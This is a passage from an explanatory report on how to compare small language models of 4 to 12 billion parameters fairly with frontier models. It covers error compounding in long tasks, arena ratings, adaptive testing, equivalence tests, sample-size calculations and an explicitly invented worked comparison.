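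In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tested how small a coding model can be by training models from scratch on nothing but recordings of coding agents at work. He evaluated them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A model with 22.8 million parameters, excluding embeddings, solved 3 tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34, or 37%. Both are far below 4B. Because they had no general training, they would presumably be useless for most other work. Fixing bugs clearly needs much less stored knowledge than AA-Omniscience does, since the model can read the code it has to repair.

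### Errors over many steps

In a job like the accountant's invoice reconciliation, one uncorrected error ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A 50-step job therefore succeeds 36% of the time at p = 0.98 and 78% of the time at p = 0.995.

By the same formula, a model has an even chance of having failed after ln 0.5/ln p steps, which is 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 138 at p = 0.995. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of success.

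Real agents can often recover from errors, because a program crash is a sign that something went wrong. If the model detects and repairs 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the 50-step job succeeds 82% of the time. A small model could therefore do well on long coding tasks, where tests catch mistakes, and badly on a 50-step research summary, which has no such checks.

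Even strong models are less reliable than their scores on single attempts suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 frontier models and faster, cheaper ones on simple questions, grouped in families of four variants. The top five got 96% to 98% of questions right in one attempt but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The least reliable model solved nearly every family at least once but succeeded consistently on fewer than a fifth. Most of the errors involved reading images, so the figures don't apply directly to coding or office work.

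### The case for small models in narrow steps

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA draw a different conclusion from long tasks. They argue that most steps in an agent system don't need a large model. The model typically repeats steps such as picking a tool, filling in a form or turning a request into a database query, using the same format each time. A model under about 10 billion parameters can learn such a step from examples. They estimate that a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

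"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes recording the calls an agent makes, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group, while a large model handles the rest. It estimates that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, three open-source agent systems. These estimates are judgements based on the systems' designs, not results from running them with small models.

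Whether this works depends on how reliable the small model becomes at its steps. Take a 50-step job on which a large model succeeds 99.8% of the time per step, and give 30 of the steps to a small model at a twentieth of the cost:

| Who does the steps | Small model, per step | Whole job succeeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | | 90% | 100 |
| Both, small model fine-tuned | 99.5% | 83% | 43 |
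| Both, small model as released | 98% | 52% | 43 |

With the fine-tuned model, each successful job costs less than half as much as with the large model alone. With the ordinary small model, almost half the jobs fail, and the user has to find out which ones. Using a small model for narrow steps saves money only if failures are easy to spot or the model gets those steps right almost every time.

Larger models generalise better, and Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues accept that this matters for open-ended conversation and for steps that need broad understanding. Their argument applies to systems that first split the work into small pieces, so it gives no reason to expect a 9B model to replace a frontier model on a whole task. Something, usually a larger model, still has to plan the split.

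### Arena ratings

Exams and agent tests have a right answer, but many people use chatbots for work that has none, such as writing a letter or explaining a topic. LM Arena measures preference in these cases. A user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

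A 50-point lead means winning 57% of votes, ignoring ties. In Epoch AI's data, the best open models that run on a single graphics card trail the frontier by 83 points, which means the frontier model wins 62% of votes. Users still prefer the weaker model 38% of the time, so they are not seeing large differences in most answers.

This is partly because many prompts are easy for both models. Suppose both answer 80% of prompts equally well, so voters split evenly, and the frontier model wins 90% of the votes on the rest. It then wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58% overall, a lead of only 56 rating points. An ordinary user might be content with either model, but someone who asks only the harder prompts would find the small one much worse.

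Arena ratings and exam scores can also rank models differently. In spring 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B was rated about 50 points above the May 2024 release of GPT-4o in the arena. On GPQA Diamond, Google DeepMind reported 42.4% for Gemma, while Epoch AI's table gives 49% for GPT-4o. The 6.6-point difference is little more than one standard error, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was better at science. But the scores don't suggest that Gemma was better either, and voters may have preferred the layout, tone or length of its answers.

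Developers can train for these preferences. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on data from the arena and compared its answers with a stronger model's on arena-style prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the training data. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had ratings that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could submit more models for testing.

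Epoch AI measured a longer lag for open models on the arena than on exams, so these results don't show that the arena favours small open models in general. Unequal access to arena data may be one reason for the longer lag. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Gemma 3 had open weights, but its developer, Google, was one of the two companies with the most data.

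## How to compare models of 4 to 12 billion parameters fairly

A tester can avoid most of the problems with existing comparisons by deciding a few things before running any model. Evaluators already do nearly all of this, but seldom in the same comparison.

### Write the claim down first

A fair comparison starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Qwen3.5 9B matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, the frontier model of March 2025, to within 5 points on unseen science questions". "Small models now match the frontier" is too vague, because somebody can always find a test and an old model that make it true. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the three stages of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which also begins with defining objectives and choosing tests.

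The "5 points" is the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match. The tester has to fix it before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any gap a match. One way to choose it is to convert it into time. The frontier gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, so a 5-point margin allows an error of about two and a half months in the estimated lag behind the frontier. That error is tolerable in a claim about the frontier of a year or two ago, but not about the frontier of last spring.

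A wider margin makes it easier for two scores to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each of 12 models scored equivalently in the two languages, using a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, although four had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points. The model with the 4.8-point gap would have failed with a margin of 4.

### Models to run

One small model against one frontier model can't show whether a good result comes from the small model's size, its date or its developer. A grid of sizes and vintages helps to separate them:

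| Released | About 4B | About 8B | About 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
| 2025 | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B, K2 Horizon 7B | Gemma 4 12B |

Each column shows progress at a fixed size. Each row compares models of different sizes whose developers had access to roughly the same public tests. The last cell could not be filled until June 2026, when Google added a laptop model between its phone models and its 26B model (Torres, 2026, *Google's New Gemma 4 12B AI Model Is Built for Laptops*).

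The grid also needs older frontier models, which developers keep withdrawing. The tester should now run any that are still available and save every answer in full, because the models may be unavailable next year. Large open-weight models are permanent reference points. For example, anyone with enough hardware can still run DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, though it was never quite at the frontier.

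The comparison should also include a current frontier model, as a check on the test. If Claude Fable 5.2 scores no better than a frontier model from 2025, the test is probably too easy or too noisy to separate strong models, and a small model's matching score would be weak evidence of equal ability.

### One set-up, several token budgets

Every model should get the same prompt, scoring program and tools. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the program that extracts the answer from its output. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another. It also retries a failed request up to 30 times, so that a server fault doesn't count as a wrong answer.

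A single run of each model is enough to test it at several token budgets. The tester can set a high limit, say 32,000 tokens, and then calculate the model's score at 4,000 by counting only the answers it finished within 4,000 tokens. This is slightly unfair at the lower limits, because a model told about the limit might have written less.

Testers should run small models at the precision people use, which on a laptop is usually about four bits, and also at 16 bits to show how much compression hurts performance. Four-bit versions of the same model can perform differently. Singh made four-bit versions of four small models with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. He repeated this with five different samples and tested the results on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended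 on the sample. Testers should therefore publish the exact model file they used.

### Questions that are new and of middling difficulty

The questions should be private or newer than every model in the grid. Checking for leaks afterwards is a poor substitute, because contaminated models easily got past the detectors that Wang and colleagues tried. Artificial Analysis already keeps many of its questions private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun testing models on data that their developers have not seen, starting with models that read images. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has 615 public questions and 205 private ones, so a tester can compare a model's results on the two sets.

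Using questions of medium difficulty matters as much as keeping them secret, because very easy and very hard questions barely separate the models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that the cost of writing good questions rises more and more steeply with difficulty, because few people can write questions that the best models get wrong. This is a serious problem for frontier tests but a much smaller one for tests of small models, since many competent people can write a question that a 9B model gets right half the time.

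### Adaptive selection

Adaptive testing picks each question according to how the model did on the earlier ones. It uses the logistic model from item response theory, in which the information that one question gives about a model is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is the question's slope. For the same slope, a question the model gets right 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

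The test starts with the same question for every model. After each answer, a program estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question with the highest I at that ability. A model that answers correctly usually gets a harder question next. The test can stop when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive testing at Ai2 on six models partway through pretraining, four of them with about 7 billion parameters. They estimated the questions' difficulties and slopes from the results of 102 other models. To check whether scores generalized, they used each model's score to predict its rank on another test of the same ability. The predictions were off by an average of 20 places with ten random questions and 10 places with ten adaptive ones. With 500 questions, the difference nearly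 disappeared (9.1 places for random questions and 8.3 for adaptive ones). The number of questions needed to reach a set precision ranged from about 20 to more than 80 over a single training run.

The method also rarely picks questions with a wrong answer key. Stronger models are no more likely than weak ones to match a wrong key, so these questions have a low slope. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions included 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive selection.

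Adaptive testing has two drawbacks for comparing a small model with a frontier model. First, it relies on difficulty estimates based on other models' answers. A model stronger than all of those soon reaches questions that none of them solved, and there is no data to rank these questions by difficulty. Second, the two models receive different questions, so the tester can't use the most precise test for a match, which compares their answers question by question.

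As a compromise, the tester can use the method to build a fixed set of questions that every model takes. The tester runs a few dozen reference models on a large private pool and keeps the questions that a model of roughly the right ability should answer correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. A question at either end of that range still gives 84% of the maximum information. The reference models should not include the ones under comparison, because a model's lucky and unlucky answers would then influence which questions are kept. Hofmann and colleagues excluded their six models and close relatives for a similar reason.

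### Separate results for separate abilities

A fair comparison reports separate scores for at least five abilities: reasoning, recalling facts from memory, finding facts with a search tool, coding, and completing long tasks. In the search test, all the models should search the same saved collection of documents, because live web results change from week to week. Artificial Analysis already scores several of these abilities separately.

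Even a single test can measure more than one ability. On WildJailbreak, a safety test, Ai2 found that results on harmful requests mostly tracked safety, while results on harmless ones mostly tracked general reasoning.

Long tasks need extra care. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves them to other documents because they raise further questions, such as how reliable an agent is and how the tester sets up its tools and sandbox. The simplest precaution is to run every task several times and report the share of tasks the model gets right every time. Artificial Analysis does this on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, where a model gets credit for a task only if all five attempts are right. A model that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts would get all five right about 33% of the time.

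### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose an older frontier model gets 14 of 20 questions right and a small model gets 10. They disagree on six questions, five of which only the frontier model gets right. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though the small model is 20 percentage points behind. If a "match" only means that the difference is not significant, a developer can get one by using a short enough test.

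The coin-toss calculation is McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version for checking whether speeding up a model has damaged it, and it suits that purpose. But failing to find damage is weak evidence that there is none. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all had inferred it from a nonsignificant result.

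Drug researchers dealt with this long ago, because they often need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Instead of assuming no difference, they assume that the two differ by at least the margin and look for evidence against that. They usually run two one-sided tests. Applied to language models with a 5-point margin, one test checks whether the data rule out the small model being 5 or more points worse, and the other whether they rule out its being 5 or more points better. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5.

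Lakens lists four possible outcomes. The models can be equivalent or different. They can be both if a large test detects a gap too small to matter. The result is undetermined if the data can't rule out either a zero difference or one as large as the margin.

Some comparisons between small and large models already use this procedure. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a 1.5B model that adjusts sound in response to ordinary requests. The margin was 0.25 on a five-point rating scale, and the 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, so the models narrowly passed as equivalent. This is decent evidence that they match on one narrow task.

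Such care seems rare. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, from papers, model cards and software documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or with published question-by-question results.

### How many questions it takes

For each shared question, write +1 if only the small model is right, −1 if only the frontier model is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of these numbers is the difference in scores. If the models are equally good and disagree on a share q of the questions, each number has an average of 0 and a variance of q, so for n questions

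SE = √(q/n).

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference. For a match, the observed difference must therefore be smaller than the margin m by at least 1.645 SE. Chance alone keeps the observed difference of two equal models within 1.28 SE of zero 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing a match, the margin must be

m = (1.645 + 1.28) SE = 2.93 SE,

which gives

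n = 2.93² q/m² ≈ 8.56 q/m².

With a 5-point margin and 20% disagreement, n = 8.56 × 0.20/0.05² = 685, or about 690 questions. The table gives rounded figures for other cases:

| Margin | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 170 | 260 |
| 5 points | 340 | 690 | 1,030 |
| 3 points | 950 | 1,900 | 2,860 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. With 20% disagreement, the standard error is √(0.20/198) = 3.2 points, and the smallest margin the benchmark supports is 2.93 × 3.2, or about 9 points. With a margin of 5 points it could never show a match, even between models with identical scores, because the interval extends 5.2 points either side of the difference. Ku's 77-question law exam was also too small, so he ran the equivalence test only on the 1,037 older questions.

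Singh's tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would give 495 questions instead of 685. Two equal models would then pass only about 60% of the time, because luck can push the result past the margin on either side. But many people who say "match" mean only that the small model is no more than 5 points worse. 495 is the right number for that narrower claim, because only one side of the margin matters.

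The 20% is an assumption that the tester should check in a small trial. Singh found that two four-bit versions of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, disagreed on 17.7% of arithmetic problems although their scores were only 0.6 points apart. Two unrelated models will often disagree more. If both score 70% and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of questions.

All these figures also assume the models are exactly equal. If the small model is really 2 points worse, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the tester needs about 1,370 questions.

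### Repeated answers and related questions

Randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), so asking each question several times and averaging can help a good deal. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because it changes the model's behaviour and can leave the scores just as uncertain.

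Running a benchmark repeatedly can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider pool they represent. One model can reliably outscore another on GPQA Diamond without good evidence that it would do so on other questions of the same kind. Claims that one model matches another are nearly always about the wider pool.

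Related questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If they are half the true size, the tester needs four times as many questions to reach the precision they imply.

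The same paper describes two checks on the procedure. The tester can compare a model with a second run of itself, where the true difference is zero, and can compare two models that certainly differ. If the first pair tests as different or the second as equivalent, something is wrong with the procedure.

Comparing five abilities takes five equivalence tests. If the small model were exactly 5 points worse on all five, each test would have a 5% chance of wrongly showing a match, and the chance of at least one false match would be 23%. Anyone who claims a match in only one area therefore has to correct for having run five tests. A claim to match in all five needs no correction, but if each test has 80% power, a small model that really was equal would pass all five only about a third of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired comparisons that corrects for related questions and multiple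 tests, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in one public ranking were not significant after such corrections.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a 9B model released in September 2026 matches F, a frontier model of August 2025 that its developer still sells. The tester fixes a margin of 5 points. The 9B model runs at four bits and F at high effort, and each may write up to 16,000 tokens. People wrote the questions in October 2026, and nobody has published them. The results, with scores in per cent and differences in points, are:

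| Ability | Questions | 9B | F | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 700 | 69.4 | 70.6 | −1.1 | −3.9 to 1.6 |
| Reasoning, 4,000 tokens | 700 | 55 | 67 | −12 | −15.1 to −8.9 |
| Facts from memory | 700 | 15 | 38 | −23 | −25.9 to −20.1 |
| Facts with search | 700 | 70 | 76 | −6 | −9.1 to −2.9 |
| Coding | 300 | 44 | 48 | −4 | −9.2 to 1.2 |
| Long tasks | 100 | 12 | 35 | −23 | −31.0 to −15.0 |

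On the reasoning questions, the 9B model alone was right on 66 and F alone on 74, so they disagreed on 140, or 20%. The difference is (66 − 74)/700, or −1.1 points. The standard error is 1.7 points, and 1.645 × 1.7 = 2.8, so the interval runs from −3.9 to 1.6. This is within 5 points of zero, so the models match. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, however, the 9B model often runs out of tokens and clearly scores lower than F.

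The coding result is the easiest to misreport, because the difference is not significant and a developer might announce a match. The models disagreed on 30% of the tasks, so the interval extends 5.2 points either side of the difference. That is too wide for 300 tasks to show a match within 5 points, whatever the difference. The tester needed about 1,030 tasks.

The results justify saying that, with up to 16,000 tokens per answer, the four-bit 9B model scores within 5 points of F, a frontier model from thirteen months earlier, on unpublished reasoning questions of medium difficulty. The 9B model is worse than F at recalling facts, looking them up and completing long tasks, and the coding test was too small to show which model is better. The results don't justify the broader claim that "a laptop model now equals last year's frontier".

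### What to publish

Singh proposes a standard of five lines: the margin, the paired test, the disagreement rate beside the difference in scores, the number of questions against the number needed, and the question-by-question results. A comparison between different models also needs to identify the models and the set-up. For the reasoning result above, the report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
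|---|---|
| Claim | The 9B model (September 2026) matches F (August 2025) on reasoning |
| Margin, fixed in advance | 5 points, or about 2.5 months of frontier progress |
| Models | The exact four-bit file; F through its developer's service, high effort |
| Set-up | Prompt, marking program, temperature 0.6, 16,000 tokens, no tools |
| Questions | Private, written October 2026, reference models score 30–70% |
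| Number of questions | 690 needed, 700 run |
| Result | −1.1 points, 90% interval −3.9 to 1.6 |
| Disagreement | 20%: 66 questions for the 9B model, 74 for F |
| Checks | The 9B model matches its own second run; a 2024 8B model falls well short of F |
| Released | Prompts, code and marked results now; questions when the test retires |

### Cost

Running the small models on a laptop is cheap but slow. If each answer takes about 7,800 tokens, as Qwen3-4B-Thinking's did on GPQA Diamond, 700 questions take about 5.5 million tokens, or 76 hours at 20 tokens a second. A rented server chip that processes many questions at once and produces 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about 45 minutes.

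Running frontier models on long tasks costs more. Artificial Analysis paid $10.04 a task for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. At that price, three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $3,000.

The questions are the largest expense. At the roughly $150 a problem that Scale AI paid for GSM1k, 700 new questions would cost $105,000. Several testers could share them until they leaked or became too easy. Free exams are a poor replacement because they have too few problems. With 20% disagreement, the 30 problems of one year's AIME are only enough to test for a margin of 24 points, and MathArena's 162 problems from seven contests are enough for a margin of about 10.

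### Objections

Outsiders can't check a private test for errors like the wrongly rejected answers on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions but keeping the procedures open, with independent oversight. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each question, which a tester can do by numbering the questions and keeping their text secret. Anyone could then repeat the paired analysis, though a badly written question could still go unnoticed until the tester publishes the set.

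A common set-up can also handicap a model whose developer trained it for a different prompt or temperature. The tester can run each model twice, once under the common set-up and once with its developer's recommended settings, and report both scores. If the 9B model matches F only with the recommended settings, the tester should say so.

Any margin is somewhat arbitrary, and someone who checks medical records may not accept 5 points. Publishing the interval lets such a reader apply a different margin. The invented reasoning result would also pass with a margin of 4 points but fail with 3.

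Questions of medium difficulty for a 9B model may hide the frontier model's strengths, which show most on harder questions, so broad claims based on medium questions alone are open to objection. The tester can add a block of harder questions and report it separately, even though small models will score close to zero on some of it. If the small model scored 3% on that block and the frontier model scored 40%, the result would be an imprecise measure of the small model's ability, but it would clearly show that the two models don't match on harder questions.
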